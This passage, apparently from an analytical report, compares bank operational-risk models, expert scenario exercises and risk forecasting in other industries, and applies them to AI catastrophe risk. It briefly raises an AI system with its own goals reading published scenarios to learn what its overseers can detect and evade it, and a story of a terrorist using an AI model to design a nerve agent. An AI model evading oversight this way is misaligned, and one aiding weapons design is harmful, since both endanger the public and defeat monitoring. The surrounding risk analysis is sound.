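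A penalty of €2 billion, close to the average for the largest regulatory cases after 2008, is well within the 99.9% figure in every row of the table, so a bank could say it had "modelled" such a loss. But in the middle row, a penalty that size is expected only once in 186 years for one bank, or once every six years across thirty such banks. The public records for 2008 to 2016 contain 151 such cases. If the banks' actual models resembled these, they allowed for losses of the right size but badly underestimated how often they would happen.

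### Filing one loss in a different cell

The models also depended on how staff classified each loss. Most large losses have several causes, and staff have to choose the main one. Ames and colleagues ask how a bank should classify the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks set by submitting estimates of their own borrowing costs. It could be internal fraud, because employees submitted false figures, or a bad business practice, because the bank misled the market. According to Ames and colleagues, a large loss may make no visible difference to capital in one category but may end up "blowing up" the model in another.

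The Pareto example shows why. Suppose a bank pays a LIBOR penalty of €2 billion, and losses in both candidate cells have had a tail index of 0.9 over ten years. The business-practices cell has 250 losses above €1 million, and the internal-fraud cell has 20.

| Where the bank files the €2 billion penalty | 99.9% figure for that cell before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Business practices (250 earlier losses) | €9.1 billion | €11.9 billion |
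| Internal fraud (20 earlier losses) | €0.9 billion | €11.2 billion |

The bank's conduct and the size of the penalty are the same in both cells, but the capital figure rises by about a third in the first and twelvefold in the second. The second increase is so large because one huge loss among 21 raises the estimated tail index to 1.22. Real banks had ways of limiting such jumps, though American supervisors were wary of adjustments that relied on judgement.

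Other banks' losses could have the same effect. Because ORX's entries are anonymous, a bank that had never helped set LIBOR could find the penalties in its model and be unable to prove they were irrelevant. The event type was too broad to show which banks were exposed.

### Whether past losses predict later ones

Two studies by Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis in the Federal Reserve Board's working-paper series support the view that an unstable model may still contain useful information.

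Curti and Migueis (2016), in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses*, tested whether simple measures of a bank's past losses predict how bad its later bad years will be. They used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of losses for banks with given characteristics, such as the level that losses stay below 95% of the time, rather than the average. Measures of past losses did predict later exposure, especially measures of how often a bank had suffered losses.

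The result for frequency makes sense given how the models behave. With 250 losses in ten years, a bank can estimate its average annual number of losses to within about 12%. Its estimate of the tail is far less certain, because one or two events can shift it.

In *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk*, Curti and Migueis (2023) found that American banks' past losses helped to predict later ones even after adjusting for a wide range of financial characteristics. This adjustment matters because banks with many losses may be larger or in riskier lines of business. Curti and Migueis suggest that a loss history reflects hard-to-measure things such as the quality of a bank's internal controls, its culture and its appetite for risk. This is plausible, but the result would look the same if past losses stood in for some other lasting difference between banks.

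In a reply to the first study, Sands and colleagues accept that past losses predict the more frequent kinds of loss, such as card fraud and data-entry errors, but argue that they don't predict the extreme events that make up most of the total. They also suspect that part of the statistical link is spurious. After the LIBOR scandal, banks settled with one regulator after another over several years, so an early settlement predicts a later one in the data because both come from the same misconduct. Controlling for a bank's finances, as the 2023 study did, would not remove this problem. A researcher would have to treat all the settlements from one failing as a single event.

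Sands and colleagues also argue that, because penalties rose so steeply after 2008, a model using a bank's own history would have "massively underestimated" what most large Western banks lost from 2009 onwards, and might overestimate losses now. They base this on yearly totals in the public records. They did not fit a model to the earlier data and measure its errors, so they cannot say how large the underestimate would have been. It is hard to dispute that the model would have guessed too low, though, since Lloyds alone set aside an amount for payment protection insurance equal to more than a third of all the losses in the Basel survey that ended before the crisis.

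The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about which banks will lose more and the other about how much they will lose. Suppose a model estimates bad-year losses of €200 million for one bank and €100 million for another, and the banks then lose €2 billion and €1 billion. The model ranked the banks correctly, but each estimate was a tenth of the actual loss. Curti and Migueis have good evidence that models can rank banks. They do not show that anyone could have estimated the size of the losses, and Sands and colleagues have the stronger argument on that question. A supervisor can use a ranking to decide which bank to inspect first, but a bank deciding how much capital to hold needs to know how large its losses could be.

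Capital requirements under the AMA also responded to losses, but much of the response came too late. Ames and colleagues collected figures from 16 large European, Australian and Canadian banks that used the AMA. Between 2008 and 2012, their risk-weighted assets for operational risk, the amount from which supervisors calculate required capital, rose by about a third, from $559 billion to $737 billion. The increase was a response to losses that the banks had already begun to take. The two simpler Basel II methods, which used a bank's income, were less responsive. According to a 2014 Basel Committee document that Peters and colleagues quote, requirements under these methods stayed level or even fell while losses were rising.

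### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the AMA

In 2014 the Basel Committee proposed to replace only the simpler methods, but by March 2016 it had decided to end the AMA as well. It said, as quoted by Hadley and colleagues, that modelling operational risk for capital rules was "unduly complex", that results varied too much between banks, and that some banks ended up with too little capital. The Committee had expected banks' methods to converge as banks gained experience, but the methods had not converged.

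Differences in national practice made comparison even harder. Most of the largest American banks used the AMA, while Barclays was the only one of the four largest British banks that did. In mid-2014, operational risk made up a median of 24% of risk-weighted assets at eight large American banks, nearly twice the 13% that Ames and colleagues had found elsewhere for 2012. Either the American banks were about twice as risky or, as Ames and colleagues think more likely, their approved models were much more conservative.

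Some of the people who built the models largely agreed with the diagnosis. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, who all worked on operational risk at large banks, wanted to keep internal models. But in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), they conceded that no bank had enough data to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years loss with any precision. They thought the 99.9% standard practically guaranteed unstable results and that a less extreme percentile would have worked better.

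The decision is only indirect evidence of how well the models predicted losses. The committee wanted figures it could compare across banks, and two models can disagree widely without anyone knowing which is more accurate. Its complaint about insufficient capital is more relevant, but applied only to some banks.

### The replacement formula

The replacement has applied in the international rules since 1 January 2023, as the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* records. It takes two ingredients from a bank's accounts and loss records:

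Capital = BIC × ILM, where ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

BIC, the business indicator component, measures the bank's volume of business. The bank combines its interest, fee and trading results, averaged over three years, into a business indicator. It then takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. ILM, the internal loss multiplier, equals 1 when LC and BIC are the same.

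The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works out the first part for a bank with a business indicator of €35 billion:

BIC = 0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 29 + 0.18 × 5 = €5.37 billion

If that bank has lost an average of €358 million a year, its LC is also €5.37 billion and its capital stays at that amount. Other loss histories give these results:

| Average annual loss over ten years | LC | Multiplier | Capital |
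|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €2.91 billion |
| €358 million | €5.37 billion | 1.00 | €5.37 billion |
| €716 million | €10.74 billion | 1.24 | €6.66 billion |
| €358 million, plus a single loss of €5 billion | €12.87 billion | 1.32 | €7.07 billion |

A bank with twice the losses must hold only 24% more capital. The single €5 billion loss adds €1.7 billion, but only after the bank has suffered it. That addition then stays in the calculation for ten years.

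Peters et al. and Mignola et al. published objections to the March 2016 draft of the formula, which gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and still more to those above €100 million. The final version dropped these weights, so some of the objections apply to it more than others.

Peters and colleagues mainly complained that the draft formula was unstable. In their simulations, a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next even though its risks had not changed. The final formula is much steadier. The required capital of the bank in the table would double only if it had a single loss of almost €28 billion on top of its usual losses.

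The complaint by Mignola and colleagues, however, applies even more strongly to the final formula. They compared two banks with the same income and the same average losses, one with many small losses and the other with a few very large ones. The second bank is far more likely to have a catastrophic year, and a model of the AMA type would have required it to hold about 33 times as much capital as the first. The draft would have required at most 1.5 times as much. The final formula uses only average losses, so both banks would hold the same amount. It is stable largely because it leaves out the heavy tail, which was both the hardest part to estimate and the most important.

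Both papers also object that the formula uses only past data, which is true of the final version too. Peters and colleagues note that it ignores scenarios and newly identified threats, and that it gives banks a reason to under-report their losses. Mignola and colleagues imagine two similar banks that discover the same weakness. One pays to fix it and the other does nothing, yet for years both must hold about the same capital. Under the AMA, the first bank could at least try to show that its risk had fallen. Ames and colleagues doubt that this worked in the United States, where the industry believed supervisors let scenarios and reviews of controls raise a bank's required capital but never lower it.

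### Adoption in the United States

The international rules let a national supervisor leave out banks' past losses by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Australia as having done so, while Canada counts past losses.

The United States had not finished adopting the new approach in early December 2026. Its regulators first proposed a version in July 2023, in which a bank's loss history could raise its capital requirement but not reduce it. On 19 March 2026 they issued a new proposal, which would apply a standardised charge for operational risk to the largest banks, broadly those with at least $700 billion in assets, and would remove the loss multiplier (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The proposal set no deadline for compliance (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, May 2026).

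Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the central bank should complete the rules by the end of the year, according to *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026). The Board then scheduled its vote for 10 December, as *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reported on 6 December.

If the final rule follows the March proposal, two American banks with the same volume and mix of business will hold the same capital for operational risk, even if one has lost billions and the other almost nothing. Regulators would not be using the information that Curti and Migueis found in each bank's own loss record. Industry-wide past losses would still have some influence, because the proposal gives a 70% discount on net income from investment management and some treasury services, where operational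 losses have historically been lower.

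## Expert foresight: what scenario exercises and risk surveys catch

Loss records cover only what has already happened, so Basel II required banks using the AMA to add scenario analysis, in which experts supply both the scenarios and the estimates. The O'Reilly textbook chapter *Scenario Analysis* describes the purpose as capturing rare, catastrophic events. Panellists at a London conference similarly argued that a model built without scenarios could miss some events altogether, as reported in *Scenarios fill the speculative gaps, op risk panel says*. How much scenarios help depends largely on whether the experts name the failures that later happen.

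### Scenario workshops at banks

Banks usually wrote their scenarios in workshops. *Calculated Risk*, in The Actuary, describes a structured version in which staff who know the business list their main worries and choose a few to analyse. The organisers then collect evidence on each one, including the bank's own losses, losses elsewhere, audit reports and case studies. The experts' estimates become a loss distribution, which the bank adds to its capital model.

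Workshops of this kind have two well-known biases. One is anchoring, in which experts keep their estimates close to recent events, and there is no agreed remedy for it. *Calculated Risk* recommends giving the experts past losses as reference points, while Acadifi's *How does scenario analysis work for operational risk*, a study guide for a risk-management exam, recommends keeping specific past losses out of the discussion. The other bias is gaming, in which a business unit may play down its risks because a high estimate could raise its capital charge. Banks were still discussing how to limit gaming in early 2026, after the AMA had ended, according to ORX's *Scenarios Working Group January Discussions* (2026).

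In 2008, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision ran the first survey in which supervisors collected scenarios internationally. Sixty-five banks submitted 9,687 scenarios, and the median bank used 115. The most common subject was errors in execution and processing, which made up 29% of the typical bank's scenarios.

The banks had imagined many losses larger than any they had suffered. At many of them, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about 20 to one. But at the AMA banks, the scenarios implied roughly the same frequency of large losses as the banks' own records, which could happen if each scenario was given a low probability. That agreement could come from good judgement or from anchoring on the records.

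### Comparing the scenarios with later losses

According to the scenarios, the typical bank expected a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and a loss above €194 million once in 1,000 years. The second figure is only 2.2 times the first, whereas in the Pareto example with a tail index of 0.9, the same step multiplies the loss by about eight. The ratio is rough, because these are medians across banks and the survey's analysts had to fit curves to some of the scenarios. But it suggests that the experts imagined a much thinner tail than banks' losses turned out to have.

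The 151 large regulatory penalties of 2008 to 2016 came after most of the survey's data and averaged $2.3 billion. The banks that paid them were mostly far larger than the typical bank in the survey, so a fair comparison has to scale the estimates up. If 30 large banks had each expected losses ten times the typical bank's, each would have expected a loss above €1.94 billion once in 1,000 years, and the group would have expected one about every 33 years. Like the statistical models, the experts seem to have badly underestimated how often such losses would happen.

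To find out whether the experts had foreseen the mechanisms, a researcher would have to check each later loss against a bank's scenario library as it stood in 2007. The Basel Committee's survey compares scenarios only with losses the banks had already recorded, and ORX's public summary of its 2026 loss data includes no such check. Neither can show how often a library included a mechanism before it caused a loss.

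Banks may also share their blind spots. ORX's *Operational Risk Horizon in 2026* (2026) reports that ORX sells access to a library of scenarios drawn from real industry information, and that many firms use its scenario service to test their resilience. A common library saves work and lets a small bank learn from a large one's mistakes. But if the library omits a danger, many banks could overlook it, and the most costly episodes after 2008 hit many banks at once.

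A recent exercise at euro area banks comes closer to a test of foresight. In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from a bad outcome and works back to an event that could cause it. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) asked 110 banks to each write a geopolitical scenario that would lower their main capital ratio by three percentage points. About a quarter named a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In a headline on its *Cyber risk* page, Risk.net describes the exercise as having "failed to see Strait" and adds that some banks concentrated on tariffs.

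This 25% is not a hit rate, because the supervisor asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one. A bank with little exposure to Gulf energy had good reason to choose something else. Calculating a hit rate would also require knowing when each bank settled its scenario, since naming a closure that is already in the news takes no foresight.

The exercise was useful even if it tested the wrong crisis, because it exposed weaknesses that would matter as much in a trade war as in an energy shock. ECB Banking Supervision found that many banks planned similar responses, which may work less well if every bank uses them at once. Some banks also assumed, too optimistically, that they could keep expanding their business in a crisis.

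### Risk rankings and recorded losses

Surveys give risk managers the easier task of judging how much each broad type of risk matters. ORX's *Top Risk Review H1 2026* (2026) had more than 300 respondents and covered 16 types. Information security, which includes cyberattacks, came first, and the rest of the top five were third parties, technology, data management and business continuity. The top four have not changed since 2022, and information security has been first since 2020, according to ORX's *Material risk in focus* (2026).

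Banks' recorded losses look quite different. Cyber accounted for about 1% of the very large losses that Sands and colleagues studied. Mistreatment of customers dominated those losses but is not in the top five. Risk.net's article *Top 10 op risks* reports that as many as 80% of respondents to its poll expected information security risk to rise over the next year, and remarks that this fear does not necessarily match the losses so far. ORX's full 2026 loss report compares realised losses with perceived risk directly, but only subscribers and buyers can see the figures.

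One explanation is that risk managers may overrate cyberattacks because they read about them every week. If so, they have been wrong for years, and a bank that set its budget by those rankings would overspend on security.

Another explanation is that security spending has kept losses down. ORX reports that firms have become more effective at managing this risk, which fits, although the evidence comes largely from the firms themselves. If this explanation is right, low losses partly reflect the success of that spending, and a bank that cut its budget because losses were low would soon see them rise.

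The largest loss may also not have happened yet. ORX attributes the top ranking more to the damage a single incident could do than to realised losses. BIS's *Cyber insurance unpacked* describes how an attack could destabilise payment systems and spread between institutions. Suppose such an attack would cost banks $300 billion and happens on average once every 50 years. Its average cost would be $6 billion a year, more than all the very large cyber losses that Sands and colleagues found in nine years of records combined. Yet the chance of no such attack in a nine-year period would be about 83%.

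The low recorded losses are therefore weak evidence against the risk managers and no evidence for them, since any fear of a disaster that hasn't happened could be defended in the same way. Comparing similar banks that spend different amounts on security would help separate the explanations, as would records of attacks that nearly succeeded.

The rankings have had one partial success. Technology has been among ORX's top four risks since 2022, and the severity of technology failures nearly tripled in 2025. But "technology" is a broad category rather than a specific mechanism of failure, so the survey gives a bank little idea of what to test.

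The list of options can also affect the answers. *Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026) reports that AI risk ranked fifth in Risk.net's 2026 poll, up from only a handful of write-in responses the year before. For several years, AI had appeared in the poll mainly as a cause of other risks, such as cyberattacks and supplier errors. Part of the jump may reflect AI's new status as a separate risk, though many respondents had probably also become more worried.

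### The Atlanta data call

The terrorism insurance programme that inspired Carpenter and colleagues has published insurers' answers to its scenarios. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack. Insurers work out what they would owe under the policies in force on the date of the attack, and how that amount would be divided among themselves, their reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the federal government. The Treasury exempts small insurers.

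In the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), insurers' estimates of what they would owe after a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta add up to $10.1 billion. Captive insurers, which companies set up to cover their own risks, would owe $5.8 billion of that, larger conventional insurers $3.6 billion, and foreign specialist insurers $0.7 billion. The government would pay $4.5 billion, nearly all of it to the captives, and later recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies. The Treasury could not have learned from loss records how these costs would be divided.

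The story's precise details make these answers possible. The bomb goes off at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, so an insurer can estimate how many of the workers it covers would be nearby. The wind direction determines which neighbourhoods the caesium reaches. If insurers had been told to estimate losses from "a terrorist attack in Georgia", nobody could have added up their answers.

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) has results for two newer scenarios.

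| Data call | Imagined attack | Total of insurers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta, car bomb with radioactive caesium | $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | Newark, New Jersey | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia, physical and cyber attack on data centres | $14.6 billion |

The largest total is almost ten times the smallest, so a single scenario is a poor guide to terrorism losses in general. In the Ashburn scenario, about $12.9 billion of the loss comes from cyber effects on cloud services and only $1.6 billion from property damage and injured workers. An analyst who had imagined only the physical attack would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

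The totals leave out claims against third parties for negligence, which the Federal Insurance Office considers too hard to project. Insurers in the exercise also estimate only how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is.

### How dark speculation works

Carpenter and colleagues want estimates of both cost and likelihood, for AI catastrophes as well as terrorism. They sort catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined, which they label *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". An event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but never back. Waiting long enough would reveal every possible event, but only by letting each one happen. Dark speculation is meant to move events into the imagined group sooner.

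Each round has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures into a single estimate of the risk from observed and imagined events. The unimagined ones stay out of it.
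5. The agency publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

A story consists of linked events, their circumstances, and the people, machines or natural forces that act in them. The most useful stories also contain a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through subway cars carrying 5,000 people. The turning point is the terrorist's request to the model. If someone monitored for such requests, the security services could check laboratories for the ingredients or warn the subway's operators. Writing the story can thus suggest a safeguard even if nobody agrees on how likely the story is.

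The writers and underwriters are kept apart because writers might come to believe in their stories if they also set the probabilities, and underwriters who chose the stories might avoid those whose probabilities are hard to estimate.

### What a non-speculating analyst misses

The model compares this process with an analyst who does no organised speculation but may still happen to think of a danger. For one imagined danger, the analyst's average error is

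(π − 1) × λ × ξ

where π is the probability that the analyst thinks of the danger anyway, λ is how often the underwriters expect it each year, and ξ is the average loss when it happens. The result is negative whenever π is below 1, which means that the analyst's estimate is too low. With several dangers, the errors add up.

The Atlanta attack can supply ξ, at $10.1 billion. The other two numbers have to be invented, because the Treasury did not ask for a frequency. If underwriters expected the attack once in 500 years and the analyst had a 20% chance of thinking of it, the error would be

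(0.2 − 1) × 0.002 × $10.1 billion ≈ −$16 million a year.

The full average cost is about $20 million a year, of which the analyst counts only $4 million. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. If every such attack cost exactly $10.1 billion, the standard deviation of the annual loss would be about $450 million, but the analyst would put it at about $200 million.

The error depends heavily on how often such an attack happens. It is $162 million a year if one happens every 50 years, and $1.6 million a year if one happens every 5,000 years. Underwriters know a good deal about the cost of damaged buildings and injured workers, but they have far less evidence for estimating how often someone will set off a radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

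The model also includes a stopping rule, under which the agency should pay for another round as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing one more story. The early rounds are worth the most if the non-speculating analyst gradually gets better at noticing dangers, but the benefit can stay high if new technology keeps creating new kinds of catastrophe.

### Weaknesses in the method

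The formula measures the analyst's error against the speculators' estimate, so if their frequency is ten times too high, the analyst's supposed error is ten times too large as well. It therefore does not show that speculation brings an estimate closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses cannot be checked against reality, so they add an error term to the model, but they assume that the errors average out to zero. The banks' scenarios give reason to doubt that assumption, because their estimates for very large losses seem to have been wrong in the same direction at many banks, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

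Underwriters may also be too frightened. One inflated estimate could push the total over a threshold at which a regulator bans or delays a technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. Suppose underwriters price one story at $1 billion a year and every other story about the same risk at $20 million. The average is $510 million after two rounds and $69 million after twenty. Separate underwriters help only if they are calmer than the writers, because if both groups share the same fears, the process will produce a precise estimate based on those fears.

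The opposite danger is false confidence. An agency with hundreds of stories may assume it has covered most of what could happen, whereas someone who has never tried may suspect a great deal is missing. Carpenter and colleagues accept in a footnote that speculators could underestimate the unimagined events for this reason. Their model treats the remaining unimagined risk as given and has no method for estimating it. Writers also tend to imagine events that resemble familiar ones, so the hundredth story may add little even if it took as much work as the first.

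The model also assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that the record contains everything needed to value it. Payment protection insurance shows that this is optimistic. Banks had public warnings about it for years before they acted, and one more account of mis-selling would have helped little unless somebody had been responsible for acting on it.

Publishing the stories creates a risk that banks' scenarios mostly do not. A terrorist could learn from the stories, and an AI system with goals of its own could read what its overseers are prepared to detect and choose a different approach. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, though fewer people could then correct or build on them.

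### Scenario exercises about AI

Carpenter and colleagues propose a design but do not report testing it, and the subway story was not priced by any underwriters. They list earlier attempts to imagine AI's future in other ways, including simulation games about an AI race and the narrative forecast *AI 2027*. They regard such efforts as undeveloped and not yet part of any lasting institution.

A study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND, published in 2024, had teams of researchers play hostile groups planning a biological attack in realistic scenarios. Access to a language model made little difference to their ability to develop a viable weapon. That result is now out of date as a guide to what models can do, given Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1. The role-play was a more realistic test of a listed danger, but it provides little evidence about finding unlisted ones,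 because the organisers had chosen biological attack before the teams began. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would have found other ways to cause mass harm if they had continued.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people, language models or mixed teams could write the scenarios, but they do not test whether a model's scenarios are more varied or more realistic than a person's. Automated audits such as Anthropic's examine a model's behaviour, not the chain of events that might follow from it. A model could write 10,000 catastrophe scenarios in a day, about as many as 65 banks submitted in 2008. But underwriters would then become the bottleneck, because they would still have to decide which ones to price. If the same model also did the pricing, its scenarios and probabilities could share the same blind spots, and the pricing would no longer be an independent check on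 the scenarios.

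## Comparison across industries: how far the bank record applies to AI

Banks may be unusually bad at foreseeing their own losses, which would make their record a poor guide to AI. Engineers and insurers also list what could go wrong and estimate how likely it is. In a few cases, later evidence shows how far off those estimates were.

### Early Space Shuttle flights

NASA estimates accident risk mainly with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the sequences of events that could destroy a vehicle, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. If they leave a sequence off the list, they in effect give it a probability of zero.

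*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied a late and much fuller PRA of the Space Shuttle to its earlier flights. The model drew on 30 years of flying, including the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) reports that the model put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at 1 in 12.

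In 1982 a consultancy relied on engineering judgement and put the risk of losing a Shuttle between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, roughly 80 to 800 times too low in hindsight. In 1983 a second consultancy made more use of historical data and estimated about 1 in 35, within a factor of three of the hindsight figure. After the Challenger accident the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. NASA therefore had a fairly good estimate available, along with several bad ones, although the Shuttle's programme manager later said there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, according to collectSPACE.

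The hindsight figure may be somewhat high. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, and at a constant risk of 1 in 12, the shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of making the 24 safe flights that came before Challenger was lost on the 25th.

Benjamin and colleagues measured how much a careful analyst would have missed by removing from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown, so about four-fifths of the risk came from dangers that it would have left out or underrated.

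Benjamin and colleagues classify both the Challenger and Columbia accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Feynman describes how managers accepted a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. In the terms used for banks, people foresaw the mechanism but underestimated how often it would cause a disaster, and did not act on the warnings.

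### A margin for unknown and underappreciated risk

Benjamin and colleagues propose that NASA add a margin to its calculated risk. They base the size of the margin on the history of the Shuttle and several other launch vehicles.

| Conditions | Unknown and underappreciated risk, as a multiple of known risk | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with risk now level | 0 | 0% |
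| New system, mild time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | About 1 | 50% |
| New system with moderate time pressure, or with significant pressure but safety first | About 2 | 67% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | About 4 | 80% |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Up to 9 | 90% |

If NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew and the unknown risks are four times the known ones, the known risks must total no more than 1 in 500.

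The multiples apply only to a full PRA backed by experience with similar systems, so AI developers don't belong in either of the bottom two rows. They have no comparable estimate to multiply, and a benchmark score of 0.81 can't replace one because it is not a probability of catastrophe.

The evidence for the multiples is also thin. The 9 comes from one family of Soviet rockets, and the analysts inferred the family's early "known" risk from flight records because nobody had made a PRA at the time. The table's multiple of 1 comes from the American Delta rocket, whose early flights showed almost no gap between known and total risk. But Delta had inherited many fixes from an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

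Nuclear power offers a rougher comparison. The first full PRA of American reactors, published in 1975, implied one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, three such accidents had occurred worldwide in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000. That is about four times the predicted rate, but with only three accidents the true ratio could be from just under 1 to about 12. Two of the three happened outside the United States, in reactors the study had not covered. The causes are more informative than the ratio. Benjamin and colleagues judge that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl arose from equipment problems and human errors that the risk analyses of the time had left out, and that only Fukushima came from a known risk.

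NASA's 80% includes known dangers that engineers underrated, while the bank estimate of 42% covers only losses whose mechanism was unforeseen. Bank estimates that also count underestimated dangers range from 63% to 85%, which is consistent with NASA's figure. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since NASA's figure is a share of probability and the bank figures are shares of money.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggest writing the unknown causes into the model. If P_K is the probability of failure from known causes and P_T the probability from all causes, the part due to unknown causes is

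P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the probability of failure is 10% from known causes and 30% in total, P_U is 22%. Applying the formula requires an estimate of P_T. Rocket engineers can use the record of other rockets, whose failure rates have levelled off at around 1 in 200 launches, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 for a new design is not believable. AI has no such record of catastrophes, so any P_T would be a guess.

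### The 2011 floods in Thailand

Insurers estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes with catastrophe models. These models combine a catalogue of possible events, formulas for how intense each would be at each place, estimates of the resulting damage, and the terms of the insurance policies (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025, *IAA Risk Book Catastrophe Risk*). They became widespread after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 American insurers in 1992. A danger that the models leave out is called "non-modelled".

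The term caught on after 2011. Floods in Thailand that year lasted for months and cost insurers $15 billion and the economy $46 billion, according to Swiss Re's *A decade on, learning from Thailand's devastating 2011 floods*. Latchman (2014), of the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, points out that no commercial model of Thai flooding existed. Earthquake models existed for Japan when the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami struck, but the widely available ones did not cover tsunamis.

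*Extreme events and insurance* (Courbage and Stahel, 2012) puts worldwide insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2011 at $105 billion, so the Thai floods accounted for about 14% of the total. The non-modelled share must have been higher, because the 14% excludes the tsunami damage.

A flood in Thailand was easy to foresee, because the river basin floods every year, as the World Bank noted in a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review. Yet the insurance industry classed the country as one without catastrophe risk. Insurers had missed a change in what a flood could damage. Japanese manufacturers had moved production to Thailand, partly to avoid disasters at home, and Insurance Journal (2012) quotes Lloyd's of London as finding that the floods cost Japan's three big insurers more than the March earthquake did. Earlier claims did not reveal this risk, because no Thai flood had ever caused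 a major insured loss. AI could cause similarly unexpected losses without any change in a model's behaviour, if many more organisations come to depend on it.

The damage to the insurance industry was limited. Verisk's *Taking a Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* puts the 2011 total at about a one-in-15-year loss on the firm's global curve and adds that no insurer failed as a result. Verisk sells catastrophe models, but its point is reasonable, because an insurer can use capital set aside for a Florida hurricane to pay for a Thai flood. The losses fell unevenly, though. According to Artemis, the rating agency S&P expected Thai insurers as a group to make a loss and some of them to have weaker capital.

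Clark and colleagues describe a crude method that would have helped. An insurer adds up everything it covers in a region and assumes that one event could destroy a certain percentage of it. This requires no data on past losses and no detailed account of the event. An AI developer could similarly count the hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on one model. However, the insurer's estimate can't exceed the total value insured, whereas no contract caps the harm an AI model could do to outsiders.

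### Risk modelling in five industries

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk. They define risk modelling as two linked tasks: tracing step by step how a hazard leads to harm, and estimating how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be.

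They draw two lessons. The first is that mature industries often make risk modelling compulsory and tie it to international standards. The second is that all five industries combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event. An example is a rule that a reactor must survive the rupture of its largest cooling pipe, which the operator cannot avoid by arguing that a rupture is improbable.

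For AI, Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits on risk set in advance. Developers would keep updating the risk models with test results and incidents. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers now mostly measure capabilities, and that these measurements should inform a risk estimate rather than replace one. They also want research into AI systems whose safety can be proved, because developers cannot yet give firm guarantees about AI models whose inner workings they do not understand.

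The bank record supports the case for deterministic requirements, because a rule that a bank must survive a given loss does not depend on anyone's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year event. It gives less support to comparing estimates with fixed limits. Banks using the Advanced Measurement Approach did roughly that for operational risk, and approved models produced estimates that differed several-fold. Audits would catch careless work, but the banks' main problem was a lack of data on extreme losses, and AI developers have even less.

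### AI use and losses at American banks

Banks also use AI, and one study links that use directly to operational losses. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve covering 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 at 36 large American banking groups between 2010 and 2018. They measured each group's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills, taken from a large database of résumés.

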